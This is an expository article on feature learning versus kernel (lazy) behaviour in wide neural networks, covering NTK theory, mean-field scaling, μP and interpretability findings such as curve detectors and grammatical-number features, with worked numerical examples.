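# Feature learning in wide neural networks and why it matters for interpretability and AI safety

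## Hidden features, width and kernels

Feature learning is the process by which training changes the quantities that a neural network computes internally from its inputs. An untrained image classifier computes arbitrary combinations of pixels. After training, some of its internal quantities track edges, curves or dog heads, although nobody specified any of these. A network can also fit data without learning features, by keeping its initial arbitrary quantities and learning only how much weight to give each one. It then behaves like a *kernel method*, an older and much better understood kind of statistical predictor. Whether a network learns features depends largely on its width and on how the programmer scales its initial weights and learning rates. The distinction matters to mathematicians who want a theory of deep learning and to researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on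 inside trained networks. Some of these researchers hope to check AI systems for dangerous behaviour by examining their internal features.

### A network small enough to write down

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Two layers are enough to show most of what matters here:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), with i running from 1 to n

The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The hidden layer has n units, where n is called the width, and each unit i has its own list of weights wᵢ. The unit multiplies each input number by the matching weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function φ. A common φ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result, hᵢ(x) = φ(wᵢ · x), is the unit's hidden activation, and the list of all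 n activations, h(x), is the layer's representation of x. The second layer multiplies each activation by an output weight aᵢ and adds up the products.

Before training, the programmer draws all the weights at random, usually from a bell curve centred on zero. (If every unit started with identical weights, every unit would receive identical updates and they would stay copies of one another for ever.) Training then proceeds by gradient descent: measure the error, work out how a small change in each weight would affect it, and move every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. For the squared error ½(f(x) − y)² on one example with target y, and a step size η called the learning rate, the updates are

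change in aᵢ = −η (f(x) − y) hᵢ(x)

change in wᵢ = −η (f(x) − y) aᵢ φ′(wᵢ · x) x

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Only the second rule alters the hidden activations.

For example, a network might have two hidden units, with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1, 0.5), a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = −1, and receive the input (1, 1) with target 1.5. The first unit's activation is 1. The second unit's sum is −0.5, so the ReLU sets its activation to 0. The output is 0.5, which is too low by 1. With η = 0.1, one training step raises a₁ to 0.6 and moves w₁ to (1.05, 0.05). The second unit's weights don't change, because the ReLU is zero and flat at −0.5. The first activation is now 1.10 and the output is 0.66. If only the a's were trained, the output would be 0.60. The error falls either way, but training only the a's leaves the network's representation of the input unchanged.

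Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient of a network as it trains. But millions or billions of weight updates interact, and it isn't obvious from the equations what the hidden units will end up computing.

### What a feature looks like

In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that a network encodes internally. Curve detectors are probably the best documented case. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) studied ten units in one early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. Each unit responds to curved edges at a preferred orientation, largely regardless of colour and brightness. As the image rotates, one unit's activation fades and that of the next unit in the family rises. Artificial drawings of curves raised activations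 to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for ordinary images. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations of the unit under study, and the strength of those activations cleanly separated his categories.

The weak activations are less clearly tied to curves. That unit fires in only 11 percent of cases, mostly faintly, and curves and imperfect curves together account for just 55 percent of its average output. The team attributed much of the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. This is plausible, because a second look at many of the "unrelated" images revealed faint curves. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) offer a stronger argument in *Zoom In*. They set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of how it works, and got units that behave much like the originals. Gradient descent produced the original curve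 detectors as a by-product of training InceptionV1 only to sort images into categories.

Language models have features for grammar. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied how Pythia-70M, a small open model, represents singular and plural. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary models that rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Given "the men in the park", Pythia-70M normally continues with a plural verb such as "are". When the researchers deleted the plural features from the activations at the subject noun, the model produced singular verbs, and when they added the same features to singular nouns, it produced plural ones. Singular features had much less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and uses the singular by default. Two larger models,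 Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, gave similar results. Grammatical features can also be shared across languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that for most of the grammatical concepts it examined, including gender, tense and case, several features serve nearly all the languages that mark the concept.

### Features as directions

The ten curve detectors are single units, but not every feature is. Olah and colleagues found many counterexamples, including a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The curve detectors also leave gaps in the range of orientations they cover. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve features that fill such gaps, each of which is a combination of several units.

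A feature can therefore be described by a direction. The vector h(x) is a point in a space with one axis per hidden unit, and a direction in that space is a list of n numbers v. The strength of the corresponding feature on input x is the weighted sum v · h(x). A single unit is the special case in which v has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. The output of the two-layer network above is the strength of the feature with direction a = (a₁, …, aₙ).

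The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that networks encode features this way in general. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), the current usage goes back to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which stated that neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space. The survey counts 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The hypothesis is attractive partly because it allows a layer to hold more features than it has units, provided that few are active at once, which is usually called superposition. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but for many more at nearly right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves theorems relating the number of features per unit to how many are active on each input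 and how precisely the next layer can read them off.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that *all* features are directions, is false. Lee and colleagues list language models that lay out the days of the week in a circle, and recurrent networks that store the position of a word in nested shells. The weak form, that some features are directions, has ample evidence but is almost impossible to refute. The survey therefore proposes that each claim be about one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs. An experiment with the board game Othello shows why this precision matters. Researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the hidden activations, on a model that had learned from records of games. Probes for black against white discs reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99 percent. The model did represent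 the board linearly, but in terms of whose discs they were rather than their color.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish between a feature being readable from the activations and the model using it to produce its output, which researchers often conflate. Even intervening on a feature can wrongly suggest that the model uses it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70M that strongly promotes plural verbs when an experimenter increases its activation. But in a sentence that begins "The man that the dogs…", the feature normally tracks the grammatical number of "dogs", and the model doesn't use it to choose the verb that goes with "man".

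### Prediction by similarity

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. A kernel method predicts the value at a new input x by comparing it with every training example and adding up the scores, each multiplied by a weight:

f(x) = Σₖ cₖ K(x, xₖ)

Suppose that the inputs are points on a line and that similarity halves with each unit of distance, so K(x, x′) = 2^(−|x − x′|). There are three training examples, at positions 0, 1 and 2, with targets 0, 3 and 0. Every point has similarity 1 with itself, neighbours have similarity ½, and the two end points have similarity ¼ with each other. The weights must reproduce the three targets:

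c₁ + ½c₂ + ¼c₃ = 0

½c₁ + c₂ + ½c₃ = 3

¼c₁ + ½c₂ + c₃ = 0

The solution is −2, 5 and −2. The outer weights are negative because the middle example, with its large weight, would otherwise raise the predictions at its neighbours to 2.5. For a new point at 1.5, the similarities to the three examples are about 0.35, 0.71 and 0.71, so the prediction is −2 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.71 − 2 × 0.71, or about 1.41.

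If the targets change to 3, 0 and 3, the weights become 4, −4 and 4, but the similarities stay the same. The characteristic limitation of a kernel method is that its measure of similarity is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the targets. If two inputs are similar under the kernel but the task requires telling them apart, only more data will help. The advantage is that fitting the model means solving a set of linear equations, and theorists can analyze the solution in detail.

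The two-layer network turns into a kernel method as soon as the programmer freezes the first layer. Start the output weights at zero and train only those. By the first update rule, every step adds to a = (a₁, …, aₙ) some multiple of h(xₖ) for a training example xₖ. At the end of training, then, a = Σₖ cₖ h(xₖ) for some numbers cₖ, and

f(x) = a · h(x) = Σₖ cₖ h(xₖ) · h(x)

which is a kernel method with K(x, x′) = h(x) · h(x′). Two inputs count as similar if they activate the same random units. This holds exactly, at any width. (The *neural tangent kernel*, which governs the best known theory of wide networks, extends the construction to the case where all the weights train.) There is a practical bonus, which Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, mention in a footnote: one can describe the same predictor by a table with a row for each feature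 or by a table with a row for each training example. With three examples the kernel is a three-by-three table, and it stays that size if the number of hidden units goes to infinity.

Freezing the first layer rules out feature learning under any definition. Theorists disagree about what else the term should cover, but according to Simon and colleagues, they all agree that the network's hidden activations on a given input must at least change from their values at initialization. In the worked example, the first unit's activation went from 1 to 1.10, so the fully trained network passes this test and the one with frozen weights fails. Almost any finite network passes by at least a tiny amount, so theorists consider a sequence of wider and wider networks and ask whether the change shrinks to zero. The definition also doesn't require the new activations to mean anything to a human, so a unit that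 drifts from one arbitrary combination of pixels to another has still learned a feature.

### Why theorists make networks wide

An average over many random units is predictable even though each unit is not. Take an input x of length 1 and draw the entries of each wᵢ from a standard normal distribution. With the ReLU, the average of hᵢ(x)² over the n hidden units is close to ½, with a typical deviation of about 1.1/√n, which is 0.11 for a hundred units and 0.011 for ten thousand. The average of hᵢ(x)hᵢ(x′), which is the frozen network's kernel divided by n, is also close to a fixed value for each pair of inputs, and its typical deviation also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Different random draws of the weights in a very wide network therefore give practically the same measure of similarity, which can be computed without drawing any weights.

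Simon and colleagues compare this with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which describes a real volume of gas well. In a wide enough network, a theorist can track the population of units as a whole instead of each unit. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) explain in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* that the idea carries over to larger architectures, where "width" may mean the number of channels in a convolutional network or the size of the vector that a language model passes from layer to layer.

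When theorists first worked out how wide networks train under the conventional scaling of the initial weights, they found that each hidden activation moves less as the network gets wider, and in the infinite-width limit does not move at all. The output still changes because many tiny adjustments add up, and Atanasov and colleagues note that exact formulas exist for how well the resulting predictor generalizes. But by the minimal definition, a network in this limit learns no features. Any curve detector it contains after training was already there when the weights were randomly initialized. Lavie and colleagues add that networks in practice often operate far from this limit. Theorists have since found other scalings under which even infinitely wide networks learn features, though the mathematics is harder.

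The best understood theory of wide networks describes networks that learn no features, while interpretability researchers study the features that networks learn. Training produced the features that represent plurals in Pythia-70M and the curve detectors in InceptionV1, and anyone who hopes to find signs of deception or bad intent inside a model is also looking for learned features. How much does the theory help explain such features, and how much of its precision remains once the hidden activations can change during training?

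## How a very wide network can fit its data with fixed features

Freezing the first layer turns a two-layer network into a kernel method, but programmers normally train all the layers. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that a wide enough network can behave like a kernel method even when every weight is trained. This is because a wide network can fit its data by changing each weight very little, and any smooth function is close to a straight line over small enough changes.

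### The linearized network

Write θ for the list of all the weights in a network and θ₀ for their random initial values. On a given input x, the output is a complicated function of θ. Its first-order Taylor expansion around θ₀ is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Each entry of the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) corresponds to one weight and is the rate at which the output on x would change if only that weight changed. The right-hand side is the *linearized network*. It is linear in the weights but nonlinear in x, because the gradient depends on x through φ. The gradient's entries are fixed features, like the hidden activations of the frozen network.

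The two-unit network from the previous section shows how good the approximation is. On the input (1, 1), the gradient is 1 for a₁, 0.5 for each of the two entries of w₁, and 0 for every parameter of the second unit. The training step raised a₁ by 0.1 and each entry of w₁ by 0.05. The linearized network therefore predicts a rise of 0.1 × 1 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.15, from 0.5 to 0.65, and the true output was 0.66. The error of 0.01 is the change in a₁ multiplied by the change in the first unit's activation, both of which were 0.1. If both changes were ten times smaller, the error would be a hundred times smaller.

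Now suppose that gradient descent takes a step on an example x′ with target y′. Each weight changes by −η(f(x′) − y′) times its entry in ∇f(x′; θ₀), so the linearized output on any other input x changes by −η(f(x′) − y′) K(x, x′), where

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

This K is the *neural tangent kernel*, or NTK. It treats two inputs as similar if the same weights affect the output on both in the same direction. In the two-unit network, K(x, x) is 1² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 1.5. The output weight contributes 1 and the hidden weights contribute 0.5, so training everything raised the output by about 0.15, while training only the a's raised it by 0.10.

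After many steps on many examples, the linearized output on x is its initial value f₀(x) plus some multiple of K(x, xₖ) for each training example xₖ. Call these multiples c. If training brings the squared error to zero, they must make up the whole difference between the targets and the initial outputs. With X for the training inputs, y for their targets and K(X, X) for the table of similarities between them, the condition is K(X, X)c = y − f₀(X). Solving for c gives the trained network:

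f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

This is the calculation that fitted three points on a line in the previous section, with two changes. It now fits the differences between the true targets and the network's random initial outputs, and it adds the initial function back at the end. An input with no similarity to any training example therefore keeps the random output it had before training.

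Every smooth model has a linearized version, for which the formula is exact. The formula is useful for the real network only if that network stays close to its linearization throughout training.

### Many small changes

To see why width helps, put a multiplier in front of the two-layer network:

f(x) = n^(−1/2) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

and draw all the weights from a standard normal distribution. The sum has n terms with random signs, so its typical size is proportional to √n, and the multiplier keeps the initial output at a size that doesn't depend on the width. But the multiplier also appears in the gradients. Take an input of length 1 on which the output is too low by 1, and take a single step with η = 1. The update rules become

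change in aᵢ = n^(−1/2) hᵢ(x)

change in wᵢ = n^(−1/2) aᵢ φ′(wᵢ · x) x

With the ReLU, about half the units are active on x and have slope 1. The others have slope 0, so their hidden weights don't change. The activation of each active unit changes by n^(−1/2)aᵢ. This change is multiplied by n^(−1/2)aᵢ again in the output, so each active unit changes the output by aᵢ²/n. Activations with positive output weights go up and those with negative output weights go down, so both raise the output.

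| Width n | Typical change in an active unit's activation | Average effect of that change on the output | Active units | Total effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 500,000 | 0.5 |

The changes in the output weights supply the other 0.5, so a single step removes nearly all of the error at each of these widths. In the network with a million units, the typical activation was about 0.7 before the step and changed by about a thousandth. If the signs of these changes were random, most of them would cancel, and their total effect on the output would also be only about a thousandth.

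The same count works for deeper networks, although Atanasov and colleagues note that each weight inside a deep network changes by only about 1/n. Because n of these weights feed into each unit of the next layer and their effects add up, the input to each unit again changes by about n^(−1/2).

One step is rarely enough to fit a dataset, and small changes might accumulate over thousands of steps. A reader raised this objection under an online forum post, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, which argues that no detector of any complexity can form in this limit. The author replied that the original proof, by Jacot and colleagues, already covers longer training. It bounds the change over a whole training run, provided the error, added up over the run, stays bounded as the width grows. This condition holds for squared error and a fixed training time, because the error only falls.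 Each activation then changes by at most order n^(−1/2). The reader accepted this reply but did not concede that the network learns nothing, because some weighted sums of activations, including the output, do still change.

### A kernel that stays put

If the activations and weights hardly change, neither does K. Jacot and colleagues proved two things about the NTK in the infinite-width limit: it is the same for every random draw of the initial weights, and it stays constant throughout training. For the two-layer ReLU network and inputs of length 1, the limiting kernel depends only on the angle u between the two inputs:

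K = [sin u + 2(π − u) cos u] / 2π

An input has similarity 1 with itself, 0.47 with an input 60 degrees away, 0.16 with one at a right angle, and 0 with its exact opposite. For deeper networks, the paper computes the kernel one layer at a time. Each step multiplies the kernel from the layers below by a factor that depends on how often units have matching slopes on the two inputs, and adds a term for the new output weights. The resulting kernel depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the spread of the initial weights.

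The proof assumes a smooth φ, which excludes the ReLU, and sends the widths to infinity one layer after another. The three mathematicians thought neither assumption was essential, and used the ReLU in their own experiments. They trained networks of depth 4 to output the product of two input numbers. At width 500 the kernel grew visibly over 200 training steps, and at width 10,000 it barely changed. In another experiment, they trained networks on four points of a circle from ten initializations. Even at width 50, the trained functions varied across initializations by roughly the amount the theory predicts.

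Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, compared real networks with their linearized versions. They report excellent agreement at practical widths, across several architectures, optimization methods and loss functions. This is good evidence that the limit describes finite networks parametrized to approach it, but much weaker evidence about networks in general, because the result depends on the multiplier n^(−1/2). Other parametrizations, such as one that uses 1/n instead, avoid this limit.

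### Random networks before training

The theory of the initial function f₀ is older than the NTK. On a single input, f₀(x) is n^(−1/2) times a sum of n independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution over random initializations approaches a Gaussian (a bell curve) as n grows. The outputs on any finite set of inputs likewise approach a joint Gaussian distribution, which makes the limit of f₀ a *Gaussian process*. For the two-layer network, the covariance between f₀(x) and f₀(x′) is the kernel of the frozen network divided by n. *Neural Tangents* (2019), a paper on a software library for infinitely wide networks, credits the Gaussian process result to Neal (1994) for shallow networks and to two groups in 2018 for deep ones.

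A Gaussian process can make predictions without any gradient descent. Its prediction for a new input is the average output of an endless supply of random networks, keeping only those that agree with the training data. This average has an exact formula. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The Gaussian process typically made better predictions than trained finite networks, and the accuracy of the trained networks approached that of the Gaussian process as they got wider.

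The two limits describe different procedures and use different kernels. The Gaussian-process kernel contains only the contribution of the output weights, while the NTK also includes that of the hidden weights. In the two-layer ReLU network, if both kernels are scaled so that an input has similarity 1 with itself, two inputs at a right angle have similarity 0.32 under the Gaussian-process kernel and 0.16 under the NTK. When an infinitely wide network trains by gradient descent, the Gaussian-process kernel determines how much the initial functions vary, and the NTK determines how training corrects them.

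Hidden units don't adapt to the data in either limit. According to the forum post, discarding the networks that disagree with the data doesn't change the distribution of functions computed by the hidden units. This is because each unit contributes so little to the output that knowing the output provides almost no information about any particular unit.

### Lazy training without width

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that a network doesn't have to be wide to behave this way. They called the behaviour *lazy training* and could produce it in essentially any model with adjustable parameters by multiplying the model's output by a large number α.

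The trick requires an initial output at or near zero. Otherwise α would also magnify the random initial output, and training would have to correct a large error. The programmer can subtract the initial output, or create the hidden units in identical pairs with opposite output weights so that each pair cancels. The programmer also divides the loss by α², which is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by α², to keep training from becoming too fast.

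In the two-unit example, subtracting the initial output of 0.5 makes the output start at 0 and the target 1. With α = 10 and η reduced from 0.1 to 0.001, one training step raises a₁ from 0.5 to 0.51 and the first hidden activation from 1 to 1.01. The output rises by 10 × (0.51 × 1.01 − 0.5), or 0.151, compared with 0.150 for the linearized network. The output moves almost as far toward the target as before, but a₁ and the hidden activation each change only a tenth as much.

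Chizat and colleagues proved that this pattern holds for whole training runs of a fixed length. The weights move by an amount of order 1/α, and the gap between the output of the real model and that of its linearized version is also of order 1/α. For squared loss, they give a test for laziness that needs only the state of the model at initialization. Training is lazy if

κ = (distance from the initial outputs to the targets) × (curvature) / (slope)²

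is much smaller than 1. The slope here measures how fast the outputs change with the weights, and the curvature measures how fast the slope changes. A model with a steep slope reaches its targets before the curvature matters. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the curvature by α and the squared slope by α², so κ falls in proportion to 1/α as long as the initial distance stays bounded. Large initial weights have a similar effect. In a network of q layers with ReLUs and no constant terms, multiplying every initial weight by λ is equivalent to multiplying the output scale by λ^q.

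The infinite-width result then looks like a special case. For a two-layer network with output multiplier m(n), κ is at most of order n^(−1/2) + 1/(n m(n)). If m(n) = n^(−1/2), both terms shrink as the network gets wider, so training must become lazy. If m(n) = 1/n, the second term is 1 at every width, so the bound no longer guarantees lazy training. The usual statement that "wide networks are kernel methods" leaves out this condition on how the output multiplier scales with width.

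### A student and a teacher

The difference is easy to see in two dimensions, where one can plot each hidden unit's weights as a point. Chizat and colleagues used a fixed "teacher" network with three ReLU units to generate targets, then trained a "student" with 20 units on 15 examples. They controlled laziness through the spread of the initial weights. The student's units moved towards the directions of the teacher's three units when the initial weights were small, but stayed near their starting points when the initial weights were large. The training error was close to zero in both cases.

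Simon and colleagues reproduced the experiment with 200 student units and an output multiplier of α/n. At α = 0.1, the weights of the student units grow considerably and gather around the teacher's three directions. At α = 30, they barely move, even though the loss falls. Both runs have the same width, so width can't explain the difference. The n^(−1/2) scaling used in NTK theory corresponds to α ≈ 14 at this width, so the lazy run, at α = 30, has about twice that output scale.

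A training curve alone would therefore be a poor guide to whether a student had found the teacher's directions, but the error on new data can show the difference. In a 100-dimensional version of the task, with 50 student units and 1,000 examples, Chizat and colleagues found that the test error rose with the spread of the initial weights until it levelled off at exactly the error of the linearized model. They had chosen a task with three directions to find, and units that move during training would have much less of an advantage on a target without such structure.

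The same team saw this effect in widened versions of two standard image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, which they trained with α set to ten million. After training, essentially all of the ReLU units were active on the same inputs as at initialization. Practitioners wouldn't choose such a setting, but something like lazy training may occur in ordinary use. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model, is close to linear. In fine-tuning, the expansion starts from trained weights, so the nearly fixed features are ones the model has already learned.

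### What theorists can calculate

In the kernel regime, theorists can follow training exactly. List the errors on all the training examples. With each small step, the list changes by −η times K(X, X) multiplied by the list itself. Certain patterns of error, the eigenvectors of K(X, X), keep their shape under this multiplication and only shrink, each at its own rate. For the three points on a line in the previous section, the table of similarities has three such patterns:

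| Pattern of errors at positions 0, 1 and 2 | Rate | Share left after 1,000 steps with η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.19, 1 | 1.84 | 16% |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 1, −1.69, 1 | 0.41 | 67% |

Training removes an error with the same sign everywhere faster than one that zigzags. Jacot and colleagues suggest that stopping training early often helps because the slow patterns tend to be noisier and the network has not yet fitted them. To test the theory, they took 512 handwritten digits and chose targets that differed from the network's initial outputs by exactly one pattern. If the network were infinitely wide, its outputs should then move to the targets in a straight line. Among networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the wider ones kept closer to the line. The narrower networks converged faster, which the theory does not predict. This may be because their kernels grew during training.

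Theorists can also prove that training succeeds. Gradient descent on a neural network might normally get stuck before it reaches the lowest possible error, but if all the rates are positive, every pattern of error eventually vanishes. Jacot and colleagues proved that the rates are positive for the limiting kernel if the inputs are distinct and have length 1, the network has at least two layers and φ isn't a polynomial. Chizat and colleagues showed that a lazy network with too few parameters for its data can still get stuck at weights that are better than any nearby but worse than others further away.

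A network can fit its training data and still predict badly on new data, so it is more useful to be able to forecast the test error. Lavie and colleagues illustrate the theory by fitting a curve with more polynomials than data points. Many combinations of the polynomials pass through every point, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest coefficients. As these polynomials are usually defined, those of high degree need larger coefficients to have the same effect. Gradient descent therefore fits the main trend with low-degree polynomials and uses high-degree ones sparingly, to absorb the noise. According to Lavie and colleagues, these results carry over almost unchanged to lazy networks, where the NTK determines which functions need only small coefficients. A target made mostly of such functions can be learned from few examples. Simon and colleagues report that,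 given the structure of the input data, theorists can accurately predict a linearized network's average test error on any target function. The same mathematics reproduces *double descent*, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as models get larger.

The architecture determines the kernel, and therefore which functions the network favours. The limiting kernel of the two-layer network above depends only on the angle between two inputs. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves these angles unchanged, so on average over initializations the network would make the same predictions from the scrambled images as from the originals. The architecture contains no information about which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network, whose units each take input from a small patch of the image, has a different kernel, and scrambling the pixels would change its predictions.

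The targets enter the formula for the trained network only through y − f₀(X). If we train two copies of a very wide network in the kernel regime on the same photographs, one to tell cats from dogs and the other to reproduce a coin flip for each photograph, their outputs will be quite different. But their kernels will be practically identical, and so will the activations of each hidden unit.

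## Scalings under which very wide networks learn features

The two copies of the photograph classifier end up with the same hidden activations because of their width combined with the multiplier n^(−1/2). If the programmer uses 1/n instead and raises the learning rate to compensate, the change in each activation no longer shrinks as the network gets wider, so even an infinitely wide network learns features.

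### The count with a multiplier of 1/n

Write the two-layer network as

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

with standard normal weights as before, and take an input of length 1 with target 1. The initial output is an average of n terms with random signs. In a wide network it is close to 0, so the output is too low by 1. One training step gives

change in aᵢ = (η/n) hᵢ(x)

change in wᵢ = (η/n) aᵢ φ′(wᵢ · x) x

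With η = 1, each active unit's activation changes by aᵢ/n, which changes the output by aᵢ²/n². The n/2 active units together change the output by only 1/(2n), so the learning rate has to grow with the width. With η = n, each active unit's activation changes by about aᵢ, and together these changes raise the output by about 0.5, as they did under the old multiplier.

The typical change is therefore about 1 at every width, whereas with the multiplier n^(−1/2) it fell to 0.001 in the network with a million units. A typical activation was about 0.7 before the step, so a change of 1 is too large for the linearized network to approximate well. The step switches off a quarter of the active units because their output weights are so negative. The linearized network doesn't account for this and predicts an output of 1 after the step, but the true output approaches 0.91 as the width goes to infinity.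 The average squared activation on this input also rises from 0.5 to 0.91, whereas with the multiplier n^(−1/2) it would stay at 0.5.

Simon and colleagues trace the 1/n scaling to work from around 2018 by Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, by Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, and by Chizat and Bach. Theorists call its infinite-width limit the *mean-field limit*. In the update rules above, each unit's update depends only on its own weights and the error, and the error depends on the other units only through their average. A theorist can therefore replace the list of units with a probability distribution over pairs (a, w) and work out how each step changes the distribution.

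All random initializations give the same distribution in this limit, so they give the same trained function. Yoshua Bengio points out in Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* that this rules out the common practice of measuring a model's uncertainty by training it from several initializations and seeing how much the results differ.

### A family of scalings and a dichotomy

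There are many other ways to scale a network with its width. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified a large family of them, which they called *abc-parametrizations*. Three kinds of exponent define a member of the family:

- The programmer multiplies the trainable weights of layer l by n^(−a), where a can differ between layers. (These exponents have nothing to do with the output weights aᵢ.)
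- The initial weights of layer l have a standard deviation of n^(−b), where b can also differ between layers.
- The learning rate is η n^(−c), with the same c for all layers.

| Scaling | a (first, middle, output layer) | b (first, middle, output layer) | c | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the largest stable learning rate | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 1 | Kernel |
| NTK | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Kernel |
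| Mean-field (one hidden layer) | 0, –, 1 | 0, –, 0 | −1 | Feature learning |
| Maximal update (μP) | −½, 0, ½ | ½, ½, ½ | 0 | Feature learning |

Different exponents can describe the same training run. Adding a number to every a, subtracting it from every b and subtracting twice that number from c gives the same function at every training step. For a network with one hidden layer, adding −½ in this way turns the mean-field row into the μP row.

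One can find which limit a scaling leads to by counting powers of n, as in the two-layer example. A training step changes a middle layer's activations by the product of four factors: the learning rate n^(−c), the size of the gradient that reaches the layer, the square of the layer's multiplier, and n. The multiplier is squared because it affects both the gradient of the layer's weights and the layer's output. The factor n arises because the update lines up with the incoming activations, so n terms add up without cancelling. The first layer lacks this factor because its number of inputs doesn't grow with the width.

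Yang and Hu write the resulting change in the last hidden layer as n^(−r). In the NTK scaling, the gradient has size n^(−1/2), the squared multiplier is n^(−1) and the learning rate is constant, so the change is n^(−1/2) and r = ½. In μP, the gradient has size n^(−1) and the middle layers have no multiplier, so r = 0.

They call a scaling *stable* if the activations and outputs don't blow up as width grows, and *nontrivial* if training changes the output in the infinite-width limit. Their "Dynamical Dichotomy" theorem divides all stable, nontrivial abc-parametrizations into two regimes according to the value of r. If r = 0, the hidden activations and the inner products between them change by an amount that doesn't vanish in the limit. If r > 0, the network is in the kernel regime, where each step changes the output by the learning rate times the error times a fixed kernel.

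The theorem is substantive because Yang and Hu define "kernel regime" by how the output changes, not by the absence of feature learning. It rules out two conceivable kinds of limit. In one, the features stay fixed but the output responds to the square of the error. In the other, the features merely rotate, so every activation changes but all similarities between inputs stay the same.

The proof assumes that φ is tanh or a smooth function close to the ReLU, and that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. Some nonlinearity is necessary, because a linear network in which only the first layer trains belongs to both classes. The original theorem covers only plain gradient descent, whereas language models are usually trained with *adaptive* methods such as Adam, which rescale the update to each weight. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), a sequel by Yang and Littwin, extends the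 classification to these methods. It replaces the kernel regime with a nonlinear version, in which pretraining a network on one task still gives no advantage on the next.

The division between scalings that learn features and those that don't is sharp only at infinite width. With a multiplier of α/n, a network learns features in the limit for any fixed α, but in the student–teacher experiment with 200 units, the weights barely moved at α = 30. At that α, the activations would change in the limit by a small, nonzero amount. Engineers therefore can't use the theorem to predict how much a particular finite network will learn.

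### Why the default scaling leads to a kernel

The standard scaling, which is the default in PyTorch, has no multipliers. It draws the weights of each layer after the first with a standard deviation proportional to n^(−1/2), so that activations stay the same size from layer to layer. Problems begin at the first training step.

Yang and Hu illustrate this with a network that has two hidden layers and no nonlinearity. Call the first hidden layer h, the second g = Wh, and the output f = v · g. Suppose that the output is too low by 1 and only W trains. The update to W changes each entry gᵢ by

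η vᵢ (h · h)

and therefore changes the output by η (v · v)(h · h). The n entries of v have a typical size of n^(−1/2), so v · v is about 1. The entries of h have a typical size of 1, so h · h is about n. With n = 10,000 and η = 0.1, the output jumps by about 1,000 when it needed to rise by 1.

To prevent this, η has to shrink in proportion to 1/n. But then each gᵢ changes by only about vᵢ, which is of order n^(−1/2) and goes to zero as n grows. The output is so sensitive to coordinated changes in g that all of them have to be tiny.

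Before training, v and g are unrelated, so the terms of v · g have random signs and mostly cancel. The update pushes g in the direction of v, so the terms it adds to v · g all have the same sign. According to Microsoft Research, such a sum is about √n times larger than its behaviour at initialization would suggest.

Dividing the output by √n makes the output change by about η and each gᵢ by an amount of order η, so the learning rate can stay constant at any width. The first hidden layer would still change by only 1/n. Yang and Hu therefore multiply its weights by √n and reduce their initial values by the same factor, which leaves the initial function unchanged but makes the layer's effective learning rate n times larger. The result is the *maximal update parametrization*, or μP. They proved that, apart from equivalent rewritings, it is the only stable scaling in the family in which the updates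 to every layer and the initial output weights all have the largest effect possible without a blow-up.

Yang and Hu checked the prediction about learning rates by training ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. As the width n grew, the largest usable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/n in the standard scaling and stayed constant in μP. None of this means that standard networks of ordinary width have fixed features, as Yang and Hu warn.

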